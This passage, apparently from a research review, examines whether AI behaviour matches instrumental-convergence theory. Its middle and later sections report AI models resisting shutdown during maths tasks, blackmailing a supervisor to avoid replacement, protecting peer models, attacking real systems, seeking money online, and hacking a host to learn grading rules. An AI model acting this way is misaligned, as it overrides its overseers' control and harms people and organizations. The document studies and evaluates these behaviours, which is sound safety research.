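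*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that bigger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. Wider networks produce longer lists of numbers, which raises global similarity scores even for unrelated data. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers usually report the score for the best-matching pair of layers. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 possible pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so the highest score tends to be higher for deeper networks by chance alone.

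Their correction is to shuffle the captions, so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and compute the scores again many times. They then choose a threshold, t, that the shuffled data rarely exceed, and calculate

corrected score = (score − t) / (1 − t),

or 0 if the score is below t. Suppose a large pair of models scores 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4, and a small pair scores 0.3 with a threshold of 0.1. The large pair looks more alike at first, but its corrected score is 0.17, compared with 0.22 for the small pair.

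Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between the count of shared neighbours and capability stayed near 0.85. More capable models therefore matched more closely in which items are close together, but not in how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues proposed a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that models converge only on these local relationships.

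The correction is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the global trend may disappear because of how the correction treats the maximum over layers, so global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two sets of measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. Both objections are about how to read the global scores, and the agreement about neighbours has held up so far.

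Shared design is another possible explanation for similar representations. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so training made the models less alike by this measure. The similarity that remained was mostly in how the models processed their input, and it was greatest on hard problems, where their reasoning tended to fail. These results seriously weaken the case for treating a high CKA score as evidence of a shared picture of reality. They don't show that design explains all the similarity between trained models, because training could remove one kind of resemblance and create another. They also don't explain why a vision model and a language model should represent the same items as neighbours.

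Similar representations might also come from correlations shared across training data rather than from the structure of the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this objection and suggests that a stronger hypothesis would have to examine how models use their representations in a task. The world-model theorems do examine tasks, but they concern a different kind of knowledge, since a system can recognize that two pictures of a kitchen are alike without being able to predict what will happen if it turns on the tap. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) begins to examine whether systems that predict the results of actions also converge, which it describes as a largely unexplored question.

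## Whether AI systems behave as the theories predict

Theorems about world models can't show how an agent will behave, because an agent can know exactly how being switched off would affect its task and still allow it. Researchers have therefore tested language models in situations where instrumental convergence makes a prediction. They give a model a task, arrange for shutdown or replacement to interfere with the task, and observe what the model does. In 2026, models also provided unplanned evidence when they took harmful actions on real computer systems during tests.

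### Shutdown in the middle of a task

If Omohundro is right, a system with an unfinished task should resist shutdown when it can foresee that being shut down would stop it from finishing. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, began testing this in 2025. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls their work the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and the models had to run a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, a notice warned the models that the next use of the command would start a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

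Instructions made a large difference. When the prompt told models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0 for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the prompt added that it should comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2 per cent when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. They built a similar environment and read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning. The model often treated the maths as its main task, and sometimes treated the shutdown notice as part of the puzzle. They then changed the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times. They used a stricter standard than Palisade, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even an attempt to save finished work.

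| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the maths, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 runs. Full compliance in 1,000 runs makes a failure rate above about 0.3 per cent unlikely, but doesn't rule out a lower one. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance, and that the environment gives little evidence for or against self-preservation.

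Their results are strong evidence against a strong drive to survive for its own sake, but much weaker evidence against instrumental convergence. Omohundro's chess robot would have no reason to resist shutdown once it had played its last game. As the instrumental argument predicts, Gemini rarely complied at once when shutdown threatened an unfinished task, but always did when the task was over. Someone from Palisade has since agreed that a drive to complete tasks explains the behaviour better than a general motive to survive.

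The two remaining explanations predict nearly the same results. A model might resist because shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, or because it has misjudged which of two instructions its user cares about more. Both kinds of resistance could disappear when the user makes the priority clear. To test which explanation is right, researchers could give a model a goal through training instead of a prompt, then tell it unambiguously to allow shutdown. If resistance grew with the strength of the trained goal, unclear instructions couldn't explain it.

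Thorstad's paper examines a theorem of Thornley's about agents with a shutdown button. Thornley proves that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably interfere, meaning it will try to stop people pressing the button, whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses it. If it prefers what it expects after a press, it will press the button itself. Suppose, for example, that the chance of a press is 50 per cent if the agent leaves the button alone, 10 per cent if it interferes and 90 per cent if it presses. If carrying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 4, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 7, interfering 9.4 and pressing 4.6, so the agent interferes.

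One of Thornley's assumptions is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad contrasts this with a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat it, but that preference can change once its owner asks it not to. GPT-5 behaved more like the dog than like Thornley's agent, since it stopped resisting as soon as the prompt told it to allow shutdown. But a list of maths problems is a weak temptation, and the result doesn't show whether a request would still override a goal that months of training had reinforced.

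Defenders of the instrumental argument also point out that developers can't write a separate instruction for every harmful shortcut a model might discover. Sceptics answer that if a general instruction to respect people's wishes were enough, the problem would be much more manageable than the theory suggests. These experiments tested instructions specifically about shutdown, so they can't show whether a general instruction would be enough.

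Thorstad is cautious about the results because they come from a single study of a single task, the task involved no significant harm, and most of the resistance that continued despite an instruction came from one model, Grok 4. Thorstad thinks most results from the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is too generous to the sceptics, because the theory predicts resistance from systems capable enough to see the problem and act on it, and the three most capable models resisted nearly all the time without such an instruction.

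### Blackmail and stories about AI

Anthropic's 2025 study, *Agentic Misalignment*, tested whether models would harm people to avoid replacement or to protect a goal. In its best-known scenario, a model working for a fictional company reads emails from which it can infer that a supervisor is having an affair and plans to shut it down at five o'clock. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The Jerusalem Post reports misconduct of this kind in up to 96 per cent of tests. Models from every major provider that Anthropic tested did something similar at least sometimes. The original announcement, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces in part, attributed this to "deliberate strategic reasoning" but said that Anthropic knew of no such cases in real use.

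An obvious objection is that the models were playing a role. A secret affair, a deadline and a single way out make a familiar plot, and the human writing used to train models includes many stories about machines that resist being shut down. Anthropic has moved towards this view. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as believing that the behaviour originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Anthropic also says it has removed the behaviour from newer models.

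In one version of the experiment, Anthropic gave the models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement would have exactly the same priorities. Most still resorted to blackmail. Under Bostrom's argument, an agent has little reason to do this, because its goals would survive in its successor. Some models wrote that they distrusted the claim about the successor, which would give them an instrumental reason to avoid replacement. Others asserted that self-preservation was critical. Those cases fit imitation better than instrumental reasoning, although Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes.

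In a 2026 University of California study, models acted to protect other models from shutdown, which the researchers call "peer preservation" (Fortune, 2026). This fits instrumental convergence even less well, because saving another system doesn't usually help a model with its own task. The researchers suggest that models may be reproducing a human instinct to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. People who cite all resistance to shutdown as support for one theory are therefore probably combining behaviours with different causes.

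A program with access to a company's email could do the same damage whether it was pursuing a goal or imitating a story, but the two explanations call for different remedies. Changing what models learn from stories should reduce the behaviour in many settings if imitation is the cause. If the behaviour comes from instrumental reasoning instead, it should return whenever shutdown threatens a goal that matters enough.

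Anthropic's success on the original tests appears to support the explanation from stories, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on such benchmarks. Models also often suspect that they are being tested, so the results are harder to generalise to ordinary use. In a 2026 follow-up with new scenarios, Anthropic describes agents altering records, hiding a change to code and mislabelling a transcript. These scenarios are less theatrical than blackmail, so they are better tests for the behaviour if the blackmail plot was part of the cause.

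### Coherent pursuit or a hot mess

People who worry about power-seeking usually imagine a system that pursues the wrong goal competently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in this way or act inconsistently, in ways that serve no goal at all. They start from a standard decomposition:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a system's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the system always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

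Suppose the coffee robot should stop at a mark by the counter. Half the time it stops 1 centimetre past the mark, and half the time 5 centimetres past it. On average it stops 3 centimetres past the mark, so the squared bias is 9, the variance is 4 and the error is 13. Its error-incoherence is 4/13, or 31 per cent. Engineers then improve the robot so that it stops 1 centimetre short half the time and 3 centimetres past the other half. The squared bias falls to 1 and the variance is still 4, so its error-incoherence rises to 80 per cent. The robot is now more accurate and no more erratic, but inconsistency accounts for a larger share of its remaining error.

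Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. As models spent longer reasoning or acting, inconsistency accounted for a larger share of their errors. Hard questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this, and the researchers tested for it by splitting the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was substantially more inconsistent, although it was about as accurate.

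The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be less coherent, but this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. They seemed to learn to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

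Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They also found that averaging several attempts is a partial remedy. It divides the variance by the number of attempts, so averaging four would cut the improved robot's variance from 4 to 1 and its error-incoherence from 80 to 50 per cent. An AI acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo its first action and try again.

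The forecast goes beyond what the experiments tested. Most of the tasks had a known right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that none involved a seriously mistaken training objective, so the models had little opportunity to pursue a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues say that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve. Varied behaviour can also serve a steady goal, as Yudkowsky's example of Kasparov showed, so variation in what a model writes is weaker evidence of incoherence than variation in what it achieves.

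### Harm on real systems

The incidents of 2026 involved much longer tasks than most of those in *The Hot Mess of AI*. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player tries to retrieve hidden data from a practice network. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The incidents involved seven runs by four models, and each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and fifteen systems installed it.

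Mythos 5 also looked for money online to pay for something its plan required, a small real example of Omohundro and Bostrom's prediction that systems would seek resources even for goals that have nothing to do with money. However, Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned exercise or of attempts to evade oversight. One early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did not fit the usual picture of a relentless optimizer, since it attacked outside systems only after trying and failing to abandon its task.

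The best rival explanation was that the models made an honest mistake, because they had been told that everything was simulated. In July Anthropic largely accepted that they believed this. It then tested the explanation by rerunning the models from points within the original transcripts, with the evidence changed. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly affected what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to judge the systems real. Anthropic now attributes the incident to recklessness and to biased reasoning that favoured continuing.

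The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realized that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns, so its restraint may have been luck. The incidents therefore combine steady pursuit of a task over many hours with inconsistent judgement about when to stop, and neither the single-minded optimizer picture nor the hot mess picture describes both.

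The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5 come closer to giving a rate. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary use.

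It also shows a limitation of measuring coherence by variance. If a model does something harmful in a fraction p of its runs, and the right answer is never to do it, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is 1 − p. With 9 harmful runs in 43, it is 79 per cent. Rare harm therefore looks incoherent even if the harmful runs were purposeful.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases from October, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and another in which it accessed data despite a restriction. Anthropic judged their impact minimal. Some of these cases came from everyday use within the company, so pressure to win a hacking contest can't explain them. A tendency to treat an obstacle as part of the task fits all of these cases better than a desire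 for power does.

In the largest incident, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained internet access during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. The agents did coordinate in this case, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) emphasizes that groups of them acquired resources, chose leaders and investigated their own mortality. But the goal of the attack also fits a narrower explanation. An agent that seeks reward, as later versions of o3 increasingly did, has an obvious reason to look for the grading rules.

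In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) treat the affair as mainly a security failure, since known control methods would have prevented it. That explains why the agents could escape, but not why they then attacked anyone. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and that they underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking.

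### Why evaluators thought the risk was low

A system's good behaviour is evidence against the theories only if it could have behaved badly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was unlikely, partly because the models probably lacked a strong ability to act covertly and partly because the company had found no severe, pervasive misalignment. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, notes that the company had nevertheless raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

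METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from an internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

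If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the absence of catastrophe is weak evidence of what more capable models would do. Tarsney's analysis gives a reason, because it finds that an agent unlikely to gain great power would benefit little from trying, whatever its goals. A year without catastrophe therefore neither refutes the theories nor supports them. Defenders would need to say in advance how capable a system must be before its good behaviour would count against the theories. Otherwise, they could explain any good behaviour by saying the models were still too weak.

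That answer will soon be harder to give. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found catastrophic risk low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

### Predicted beforehand or explained afterwards

Omohundro predicted in 2008 that AI systems would resist shutdown and seek resources, long before anyone could test this. Palisade's results and Mythos 5's search for money are therefore successes for his general prediction. They surprised people who had expected AI to remain a passive tool. Omohundro didn't predict how often such behavior would occur, in which models, or that a sentence in the prompt would usually prevent it.

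Turner and Tadepalli's idea that better training methods make agents resist shutdown under more kinds of reward also predates these experiments. It is consistent with Palisade's results, in which the three most capable models tested resisted most. The evidence from later models is less favourable. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic thinks changes in training may explain the improvement. These actions weren't attempts to avoid shutdown, so the results don't test Turner and Tadepalli's theorem directly, but they show that harmful persistence needn't rise with each new model.

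In 2023, the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory, which predicts that more intelligent entities are less coherent. The early evidence was a survey in which one group of people ranked the intelligence of animals, people, organizations and AI models, and another group ranked their coherence. Later experiments, which Sohl-Dickstein also worked on, supported the theory on some hard tasks but contradicted it on easy ones, so they support only a narrower version of his claim.

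Other explanations came only after the events. Nobody seems to have derived peer preservation from instrumental convergence beforehand, though it would be easy to do so now by saying that models expect allies to be useful. Biased reasoning is harder to reconcile with theories of ideal agents. An ideal agent might attack a real company, but it would know that it was doing so. Yudkowsky and colleagues selected the events in their review of the year after seeing them, which weakens the review as evidence in a similar way. Their earlier story about Sable resembles some of what happened, but it didn't forecast how often such events would occur, so a later count couldn't contradict it.

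A fair test of instrumental convergence needs cases where its rivals predict something else. The main explanations differ as follows:

| Situation | Instrumental reasoning | Imitating stories about AI | Unclear instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown would stop an unfinished task | Resist | Resist | May resist |
| The task is already finished | Comply | May resist | Comply |
| Shutting down would complete the task | Shut down | May resist | Shut down |
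| Shutdown threatens a strong trained goal, but the order to allow it is clear | Resist if the goal outweighs obedience | May resist | Comply |

The first two rows give the simplest test of instrumental convergence. The theory would have failed if Gemini had been as ready to shut down with its maths unfinished as with its answers submitted, even though it understood the consequences and had a way to avoid them. The same result across many tasks and increasingly capable models would have been serious evidence against the theory. Gemini's behaviour fits the theory, but it also fits the explanation that the instructions were unclear. The third row would test the theory against the explanation from stories, and the fourth would test it against the explanation from unclear instructions.

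### Whether anyone has tested the rivals

The fifth warning sign is that nobody has tested a rival explanation. It applied to theories of optimization and agency much more clearly in 2021, when Yudkowsky could offer Ngo only familiar facts, than it does now. It no longer applies to the claim that some models resist shutdown to finish a task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested two rival explanations within months of Palisade's first report, and their work changed what both sides think the behaviour shows. Anthropic also tested rival explanations for its own incidents and abandoned its first explanation. These tests are more like Broido and Clauset's work on scale-free networks than Zeeman's model of aggression in dogs.

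Writers often present blackmail, peer preservation and hacking together as evidence of one broad tendency, though blackmail may come largely from stories, peer preservation has no obvious instrumental purpose, and hacking may be a search for reward. Yudkowsky and colleagues and Kapoor and Narayanan each found support in the OpenAI incident for views they already held. Kapoor and Narayanan, for example, take it as confirmation that dangerous behaviour becomes visible while the harm is still small. Neither side had published comparable odds for such an event.

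The forecast that capable AI will disempower humanity is the hardest to compare with rivals, because no existing experiment reproduces the conditions it describes. Cotra observes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine or seize human control, and that companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could verify or falsify. Before testing each new model, developers could begin by publishing how often they expect it to resist shutdown in situations like those in the table, and which explanation they would give up if the prediction were wrong.
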